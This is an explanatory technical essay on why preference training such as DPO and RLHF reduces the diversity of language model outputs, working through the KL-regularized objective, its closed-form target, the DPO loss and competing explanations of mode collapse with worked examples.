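# What diversity loss in direct preference optimization reveals about why aligned language models collapse

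## Why is DPO a test of what causes collapse?

Developers build an assistant by training a large language model first to predict ordinary text, then to imitate good answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then to follow human preferences. In the last stage, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Preference training improves the quality of answers but tends to make them less varied. Researchers call this effect diversity collapse or mode collapse, and they disagree about its cause. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the training method of the same name (DPO). DPO helps narrow down the cause because it has the same mathematical objective as the older reinforcement learning methods, but the model does not have to learn from its own output.

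### What a model loses

Suppose many people ask a model to suggest a name for a new cat. Before preference training, the model answers Luna 40% of the time, Milo 30%, Oliver 20% and Biscuit 10%. Afterwards, it answers Luna 94% of the time and each of the others 2%. Luna is a good name for a cat, so no single answer has become worse, and the loss of diversity is visible only across many samples.

These figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar. *Sample What You Say* (2026), a paper on training models to sample from distributions they can state, cites work in which instruction-tuned models settled on one answer when asked for a random draw. The problem grew at every stage of training after the initial text prediction. The same models could still describe the correct distribution when asked, so they could express the alternatives even though those alternatives had stopped appearing in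 their samples.

The usual measure of spread is entropy. For a model $\pi$ that gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, it is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log \pi(y\mid x).$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The cat-name model starts at about 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options, and ends at about 0.29. But entropy doesn't measure quality. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can have equal entropy even when one gives only satisfactory answers and the other does not. Entropy also counts two wordings of one idea as two outputs. Experimenters therefore often measure semantic diversity as well, which is how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. They usually judge it by the distances between sentence embeddings,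 which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means.

A further quantity measures how far training has moved the model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a model $\pi$ from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order in which they are compared. It is 0.67 nats from the trained cat-name model to the original, and 1.09 nats from the original to the trained model. The reference model is the one that preference training starts from and is penalized for moving away from, usually the SFT model.

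### The objective and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model to the human comparisons. The reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. Training then looks for the policy, as this literature calls a model that chooses responses, that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

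averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

Without the penalty the solution would be degenerate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that pure reward maximization puts all probability on the response with the highest reward, or on the few that tie for it. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and exploration is perfect too. The penalty counteracts the pull, and a small identity, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma, makes the reason visible:

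$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

So the KL penalty contains a bonus for entropy, plus a term that favors outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. Rafailov and colleagues list preventing mode collapse among the penalty's purposes, so it is puzzling that models trained with it collapse.

The objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to find. Write the KL divergence as an expectation and collect the terms:

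$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Substituting this back gives

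$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the remaining KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The target distribution is therefore the best policy, $\pi^*$, which is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

In the cat example, let Luna have reward 1 and the other names reward 0. The target gives Luna 64% with $\beta=1$ and 83% with $\beta=0.5$. Every name that started with some probability keeps some, though that probability can be too small to matter.

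### From the target to the DPO loss

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula the other way. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. It disappears once the reward enters a model of human choice. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons, assumes that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards, written $r_1$ and $r_2$ for short:

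$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

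The cancellation loses nothing of substance, because adding to every reward a quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

The last step is ordinary statistics. Put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and choose its weights to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Let $y_w$ be the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and let $\rho_\theta(y)$ stand for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss is then

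$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\right].$$

Each term $\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference inside the sigmoid is the margin. The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Under ideal conditions, the same $\pi^*$ that solves the RLHF objective also minimizes this loss, but real preference datasets are too small to guarantee this.

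### Where the training data come from

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in early RLHF systems, works in rounds. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty, so that a response earns $r(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. An update then makes responses with better than expected scores more likely and the rest less likely. The changed model writes the next batch. PPO adds several refinements, among them limits on the size of each update, but its core is an older method, REINFORCE. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write out its gradient, which in the notation used here is

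$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ is the important part for diversity. It means that training averages over what the current model writes, which is called on-policy sampling. Once the probability of Biscuit has fallen to 2%, about two thirds of batches of twenty cat names will contain no Biscuit, and those batches offer no direct evidence that Biscuit is a good name.

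Offline DPO has no such rounds. Someone collects pairs of responses once, often by sampling them from the reference model, and people label them. The dataset then stays fixed. Each training step takes a batch of pairs, computes the probability of each response under the trained model and the reference model, and changes the weights to widen the margin. The model generates no text during training. If Biscuit is the chosen response in 5% of the pairs, that share stays at 5% even after the model has almost stopped producing it.

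Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that PPO and its relatives approximate gradients of the KL-regularized objective, while DPO fits a model directly to the objective's known optimum. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) group DPO with methods such as IPO and SLiC, which apply a different loss function to the same margin and also need no on-policy sampling.

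The DPO loss can also run on fresh data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies a version in which the current model generates each new batch and the loss stays the same. Experimenters can therefore switch on-policy sampling on or off without replacing the whole algorithm.

### Three explanations of collapse

According to the target explanation, a model collapses because it successfully optimizes its objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings, such as a small $\beta$, the exact optimum often concentrates on one kind of answer, so even perfect optimization would produce a narrow model. Korbak and colleagues had used the same formula for the optimum to explain why the KL penalty preserves diversity. The two readings are compatible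 because the formula allows both broad and narrow targets. The dispute is over which kind people use in practice.

The on-policy explanation puts the cause in the sampling loop. A practical guide to reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes it in plain terms: training reinforces the answers that succeeded, the distribution narrows, the narrower model finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even smaller set. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the loop a mathematical form. In a simplified model with a softmax over outcomes, the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two outcomes change according to

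$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Let Luna and Milo both have reward 1, and Oliver and Biscuit reward 0. The average reward at the start is 0.7, so Luna and Milo each have an advantage of 0.3. But Luna's advantage counts with weight 0.4 and Milo's with weight 0.3, and Luna pulls ahead although the two names are equally good.

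That theorem covers plain reward maximization. Sinha and colleagues treat the KL penalty as a force that opposes the drift and needs careful tuning. If the penalty works, equal rewards should cancel, as they do in the closed-form target, and Luna and Milo should keep their starting ratio of 4 to 3. A lasting increase in that ratio would be a departure from the target. The target and on-policy explanations therefore predict different distributions in this case, which helps us tell them apart.

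Huang and colleagues prove that the loop can do damage despite the penalty. They construct a problem in which the reference model needs at most six samples, on average, to produce a best answer. REINFORCE drives the probability of a best answer down to an exponentially small value while the average reward keeps rising. A penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy counteracts this only after most of the damage has happened. The proof uses exact gradients, so the damage comes from weighting by the model's own probabilities, not from sampling noise. However, the problem is a worst case with a single prompt, and the proof provides little evidence of how often similar problems arise in training language models.

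*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) gives noise a larger role. It argues that errors from finite samples accumulate and reduce entropy when the estimates have variance and training repeats on the results. Reinforcement learning meets both conditions. In an ablation, techniques that reduce the variance slowed the loss of entropy while reaching similar reward on the training set. In both explanations, the model's narrowing changes the data it trains on next, and offline DPO removes that step by using a fixed dataset.

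The optimizer explanation covers side effects of training that need no such feedback. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, so some other responses must become more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces a squeezing effect to these downward gradients, in which the chosen and the rejected response can both become less likely over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the probability moving to the response that the model was already most confident in. The optimizer explanation also covers small datasets and long training, since a finite set of pairs leaves most possible responses unconstrained and the loss can keep falling as the margin between chosen and rejected responses widens.

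The table gives the predictions in their strictest form, as if each explanation were the only cause.

| | Target explanation | On-policy explanation | Optimizer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Diversity falls to the level of the target | Little or no loss | Diversity falls, possibly below the level of the target |
| Longer training | The loss levels off near the target | No growing loss on fixed data; a growing loss on fresh samples | The loss continues past the target |
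| Fresh sampling | Much the same end point | More collapse | Possibly less collapse, because rejected responses are no longer unlikely ones |
| A changed target | Diversity follows the new target | Little lasting gain unless the change also weakens the loop | Little gain unless the change also alters the harmful gradients |

The table's entry for fresh sampling under the optimizer explanation is based on when squeezing occurs. Squeezing is mainly a problem when training lowers the probability of a response that is already unlikely under the model. Old datasets contain many such responses. A response the model has just written is usually a likely one, and lowering its probability can spread probability out again. Fresh sampling should therefore have opposite effects under the on-policy and optimizer explanations, which makes it the most useful row of the table for telling the explanations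 apart.

### What follows if offline DPO collapses

If a model loses diversity during offline DPO, on-policy sampling is not necessary for collapse. This inference depends on a well-controlled experiment. The dataset must stay fixed throughout, and the trained model must be compared with the reference model, since supervised fine-tuning may already have narrowed the answers before DPO began. Both models must also be given the same prompts, sampling temperature and chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that chat templates alone can reduce diversity.

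Collapse under offline DPO would not show that on-policy sampling is harmless, because several causes can operate together. PPO might lose some diversity because its target is narrow and then lose more through the feedback loop, and an experiment without the loop could detect only the first loss.

Collapse under DPO would not show that the target is the cause either. DPO has the same target as PPO, but its optimizer is different and can fail in different ways. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and note that either can fail independently. A collapsed DPO model might have reached a narrow target or missed a broad one. To tell which happened, one needs to know how broad the target is and whether the trained model matches it.

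DPO and PPO can produce different results even though they share an objective. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) compared them on a task of writing positive film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. An exact solution of the objective earns the most reward possible at its KL divergence, so PPO had not reached the optimum. A fair comparison of diversity should therefore match the two methods on reward or on KL divergence, because models trained with the same $\beta$ may have moved very different distances from the reference model.

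Changing the target is a more direct intervention, but it also changes the gradients. Pan and colleagues maximize entropy subject to a minimum expected reward. The reference model drops out of their closed-form solution, and the same substitution into Bradley-Terry gives a new loss for the same fixed pairs. Because this loss changes both the target and the gradients, a gain in diversity would fit the target explanation without ruling out the optimizer one. Even a simple increase in $\beta$ changes both, since it broadens the target and makes the weight on each pair shrink sooner as the margin grows.

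## How concentrated is the distribution that both methods aim for?

Whether the target distribution explains the collapse depends on the rewards, the reference probabilities and the β that developers use. With common values, the target is often extremely narrow.

### The gap between two responses

As in the derivation of DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ for each response and subtracting gives

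$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The difference in log-probability between two responses under the target distribution equals their difference under the reference model plus the reward difference divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues base their argument on this identity.

When the reference model assigns two responses the same probability, their relative probability under the target depends only on the reward, and it grows exponentially with the reward gap. A gap of 0.1 makes the better response 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01, and more than $10^{43}$ times as likely at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. A learned reward model produces scores with many decimal places, so exact ties are rare. At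 a small enough β, the target therefore heavily favors whichever response scores slightly higher, even if no human reader would notice the difference. Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus doesn't help, because probability still depends exponentially on reward.

Reward and β appear in the formula only as a ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.001 used with a checker that scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0 is therefore not directly comparable to the same β used with a reward model fitted to human choices.

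When two responses have equal rewards, as Luna and Milo did, the rewards cancel, and the target keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every β. Suppose instead that Luna and Biscuit are the good cat names, with reward 1, while Milo and Oliver have reward 0. The reference model gives Luna 40% and Biscuit 10%. As β shrinks, Milo and Oliver fall toward 0%, and the target approaches 80% Luna and 20% Biscuit, so Luna is still four times as likely as Biscuit. Likewise, if the reference model writes a correct but unusual proof a thousand times less often than the standard one, the unusual proof is still a thousand times rarer in the target.

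A response that is rarer under the reference model can match a more common one in target probability only if its reward is higher. Setting the two target probabilities equal gives the required difference in reward, which is β times the logarithm of the reference ratio. For Biscuit to be as probable as Luna at β = 0.1, its reward must be higher by $0.1\log 4$, or about 0.14. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two well-rewarded regions. Outputs in one region had reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05 under the reference model, and those in the other had reward 1 and log-probability −5.95. The formula predicts that the more probable region changes at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.132$, and in the optimized distribution it did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

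Single responses are not quite the right unit for semantic diversity, which concerns kinds of answer. Summing the target over all responses of kind $A$ and all responses of kind $B$ gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid A\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid B\right]}.$$

The exponentials give the highest-reward answers of each kind most of the influence, so two kinds with the same average reward need not keep their reference ratio. If rewards within each kind follow a normal distribution with the same mean, but with standard deviation 0.3 for sad stories and 0.2 for funny ones, then at β = 0.1 the target multiplies the odds of a sad story by about 12. Noise in the reward model can cause such a difference in spread, and the target then favors the kind with noisier rewards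 even if people don't prefer it.

### Is reverse KL to blame?

A common explanation for collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. Maximizing the RLHF objective means minimizing the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is large when the model puts probability where the target has almost none but penalizes the model only mildly for ignoring part of the target. Textbooks illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, stretches it over both, so reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

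GX-Chen and colleagues object that the illustration depends on the bell curve. A single bell curve can only approximate a two-peaked target, and how it does so depends on the direction of the divergence. A flexible model can match the target exactly, which brings both divergences to zero, so minimizing either one preserves both peaks. In their simulations, a distribution with a free parameter for every output recovered both peaks under either divergence. If a flexible model has only one peak at the optimum, the target must also have only one.

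Changing the penalty from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ does alter the outcome, but it does so by altering the target. When the reference model can produce at least one of the highest-reward responses, the new optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. With reward 1 for Luna, reward 0 for the other three names and β = 0.1, this target gives Luna 94%. The usual target gives Luna 99.99%. The forward version is broader here, though hardly diverse, and it too preserves the reference ratio between responses with equal rewards.

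Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, think language models are not flexible enough for this argument. They cite a proof that models which write one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the target's form, and conclude that the direction of the divergence matters in practice. They also show that a generalized DPO loss, with many responses per prompt and graded labels, follows the gradient of the forward KL, whereas reinforcement learning follows that of the reverse KL. They therefore expect PPO to concentrate on the main peaks of the target and DPO to spread probability too widely.

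This disagreement matters less for DPO than it seems to. The direction of the divergence has no effect at the optimum if the model is flexible, and pushes DPO toward too much breadth if it is not. Mode-seeking is therefore a poor explanation of collapse under DPO, whereas a narrow target would affect both methods. GX-Chen and colleagues accordingly claim that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

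### What the target does to a divided preference

Rewards in DPO come from human choices, which fixes their scale. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this to express the target in terms of how raters vote. Suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$. In a Bradley-Terry model that fits these votes exactly, with rewards $r$ and $r'$, the shares $p$ and $1-p$ are $e^{r}$ and $e^{r'}$ divided by their sum. So $e^{r}$ is proportional to $p$ and $e^{r'}$ to $1-p$, with the same constant. Raising both to the power $1/\beta$ and inserting them into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

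$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y')\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,(1-p)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is the log-ratio formula again, with the log-odds of the vote, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the reward difference. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and β = 1, the target matches the vote shares. But Slocum and colleagues report that people typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100.

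The table shows the result for two responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability. The reference model's entropy over the pair is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options.

| Vote | Target at β = 0.1 | Entropy (nats) | Target at β = 0.01 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 88:12 | 0.36 | All but 2 in a billion on the favorite | $4\times10^{-8}$ |
| 80:20 | 99.9999:0.0001 | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ | All but 6 in $10^{61}$ on the favorite | $9\times10^{-59}$ |

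At β = 0.1, the distribution retains some diversity when the vote is close but practically none when there is a clear majority. At β = 0.01, even a close vote practically eliminates the less popular response.

When there are more than two responses and a ranking version of Bradley-Terry can fit the votes, $p$ becomes the share of people who like a response best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. They worry about a model that gives the majority answer 99% of the time. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the majority answer has a probability of 99.996% under the target distribution.

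They extend the argument to style, and expect the optimal model to choose one of two synonyms almost always, even if people have no strong preference between them. Whether this happens depends on the size of the preference and on β. An exact tie would leave the reference ratio unchanged. A 52:48 vote becomes 69:31 at β = 0.1 and 99.97% to 0.03% at β = 0.01, and only the second is the collapse they describe. Small stylistic preferences therefore cause collapse mainly when β is at the low end of its usual range, or when many of them add up over a long response.

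Some sharpening may also be desirable. Slocum and colleagues note a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, and much of that disagreement may be random error. A target that overweights the majority acts like a majority vote, which removes mistakes if the minority clicked the wrong button but removes the minority's views if they had different tastes or politics. It is impossible to tell which case applies from the vote share alone.

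### A narrow target does not prove that training reaches it

All of this describes the optimum, but one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that training doesn't always reach it. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. They trained it by ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning with several values of β and several random seeds. Most runs learned the format, but all except one settled on a single number, usually 1, which the model had favored from the start.

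The rewards for 1 and 2 were equal, so the target keeps the reference model's ratio between correctly formatted 1s and 2s. This result would be consistent with the target if the starting model already answered 1 almost every time, but GX-Chen and colleagues describe the collapse as a result of the training. Any run that settled on 2 reversed the original preference, which the target never does when rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues derive a drift toward the more frequent of two equally good outcomes for plain reward maximization, and that drift fits most of these runs better than the target does.

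Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, start from the same formula for the target but attribute mode-seeking in on-policy training to the optimization. They emphasize that the ideal optimum of reinforcement learning preserves the ratios among equally correct answers. In a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, they trained a policy with GRPO, a relative of PPO that judges each response against others sampled for the same prompt. The policy kept both regions whenever β was above zero. On-policy training can therefore approach a broad target when the problem is small and simple, which makes it more surprising that a language model fails on a choice between two numbers.

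Both experiments use tied rewards and on-policy training. They weaken the claim that the target explains collapse among equally correct answers, but they do not test the argument about unequal rewards, which is the one that applies to human preferences and to DPO. Testing that argument requires comparing a trained model directly with its target.

### Estimating the target's entropy

Because the target is a reweighted version of the reference model, samples from the reference model can stand in for samples from the target. Draw $N$ responses from it and give each the weight $w_i = \exp(r(x,y_i)/\beta)$. The average weight $\hat Z$ estimates $Z(x)$, and a weighted average over the samples estimates any average under the target. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe this method, simple importance sampling,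 for language models. Since $\log\pi^* = \log\pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta - \log Z$, the estimate of the entropy is

$$\hat H = \log\hat Z - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde w_i\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta}\right],$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is $w_i$ divided by the sum of all the weights. Every term on the right is available from the reference model or the reward model.

The method works well when the target resembles the reference model, but a small β makes the two very different. If the rewards of reference samples follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the average reward under the target is $1/\beta$ standard deviations above the average under the reference model. At β = 0.1 that is ten standard deviations, and the reference model produces a response that good about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is the usual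 measure of how many samples contribute meaningfully. For a large number of samples $N$, it is close to $N e^{-1/\beta^2}$ in this example, which is 37% of the samples at β = 1, 2% at β = 0.5 and effectively zero at β = 0.1. Real rewards have limits, so the figures would be less extreme, but the few samples with the highest rewards would still carry nearly all the weight.

The resulting error is easy to mistake for a finding. If a single response $y_k$ carries all the weight, the reward terms cancel and the formula reduces to

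$$\hat H \approx -\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x) - \log N.$$

This depends on one response and on how many samples the experimenter drew. Someone who resampled the responses according to their weights would get the same text over and over and might conclude that the target had collapsed, even if it were spread over millions of excellent responses that the sample missed.

Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Their target consisted of stories that a classifier judged more than 99% likely to be toxic. The original model wrote such stories so rarely that finding one by sampling at random could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. They therefore train functions that predict, after each token, how well the finished text will score, and the sampler uses these predictions to copy promising beginnings and drop the others. Given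 one exact sample from the target, they can also calculate an upper bound on $\log Z$. Comparing it with the usual lower bound shows how far to trust the estimate.

They used these tools to measure the KL divergence between the PPO-trained model and its target in both directions. For toxic stories, with a milder target that weights each story by its probability of being toxic, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ was 0.98 and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ was 1.32. On a task of filling in missing text, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ was 14.1 for PPO and 4.9 for a method that minimizes it directly. A high value in this direction suggests that the trained model neglects part of the target. These results support the suspicion that on-policy training can be narrower than its target, but the models were small, the targets were much milder than a typical assistant's, and they did not test DPO.

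Ji and colleagues compared DPO with its target. They trained GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, to write positive film reviews, with β = 0.1. For one prompt, they drew 256 continuations from the reference model, estimated their optimal probabilities by reweighting, and plotted these beside the probabilities under the DPO model. The DPO model gave more probability than the target did to continuations that were unlikely under the reference model, as they had predicted from their forward-KL argument. They did not report either distribution's entropy.

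Their estimate of the target is probably fragile. The reward was the log-odds that a review was positive, so a review rated 99.9% positive scored 2.3 higher than one rated 99%. At β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the weight by about ten billion, so one or two of the 256 samples may have determined the whole curve. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that DPO misses its target, and even weaker evidence about how diverse that target is. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compared the entropy of the target with that of a DPO-trained assistant, which is the evidence most needed to support the target explanation.

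A check that takes less compute uses pairs of responses and does not require $Z(x)$. If a DPO model has reached its target, its margin on a pair equals the log-odds of the raters' vote, whatever the value of β. An 80:20 vote corresponds to a margin of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A larger margin means training has separated the two responses more than the target does. The check requires many votes on the same pair, because a single label cannot show how divided raters are. It also cannot detect probability that has moved to responses outside the dataset.

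## Does DPO training reach that distribution?

A narrow target can explain collapse under DPO only if DPO training reaches it. The derivation of the DPO loss guarantees that it does if five conditions hold. The reward and β must be the same as in RLHF, human choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the compared pairs must cover every response the reference model can give. The model must also be able to represent the target, and the optimizer must find the minimum of the loss. In practice, several of these conditions usually fail together.

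### The case in which DPO and RLHF agree

Suppose that many raters vote on each pair, and let $p$ be the share who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the model's margin on the pair is $m$, the average loss per vote is

$$\ell(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The slope of this function is $\sigma(m)-p$, which is zero only at $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Now write $\delta_\pi$ for $\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi(y_2\mid x)$, the log-ratio of the two responses under a model $\pi$. The margin equals $\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\text{ref}})$, so the loss reaches its minimum at

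$$\delta_\pi = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With Bradley-Terry votes, this is the log-ratio of the target.

Of the five conditions, Bradley-Terry matters least for the agreement between the two methods. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), the paper that proposed IPO, proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when no set of rewards can reproduce the votes. The result requires that RLHF use the reward that best fits the votes and that this reward be finite. It holds because any reward's Bradley-Terry loss equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for that reward, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

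If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and RLHF still share an optimum, but it may not reflect what people prefer. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, but nobody collects votes on C against A. The best-fitting rewards then put A above C by $2\log 4$, or about 2.77. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the shared optimum makes A about a trillion times as likely as C, although most people prefer C.

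### When every pair has one winner

Few datasets contain many votes on the same pair. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect one label per pair, or at most a few, in many practical situations. With a single label, the recorded vote share is 1 for the chosen response, and the slope of the loss becomes $\sigma(m)-1$. This slope is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The best margin is therefore infinite, and the best probability for the rejected response is zero.

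This holds for every β. Fisch and colleagues note that β can limit how fast the optimizer approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change that solution. To reach a margin of 5, where the loss is only 0.007, the model must multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 150 at β = 1, and by about $5\times10^{21}$ at β = 0.1. In both cases the loss would fall further if the odds kept growing.

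This can happen even when the true preference is not unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. At β = 0.1, the ideal optimum multiplies its odds by $4^{10}$, or about a million. But if only a few people vote and they all agree, the loss has its minimum at infinite odds. In this example, three independent raters would all agree 52% of the time. With a single rater the record is always unanimous, and one time in five the rater chooses the less popular response.

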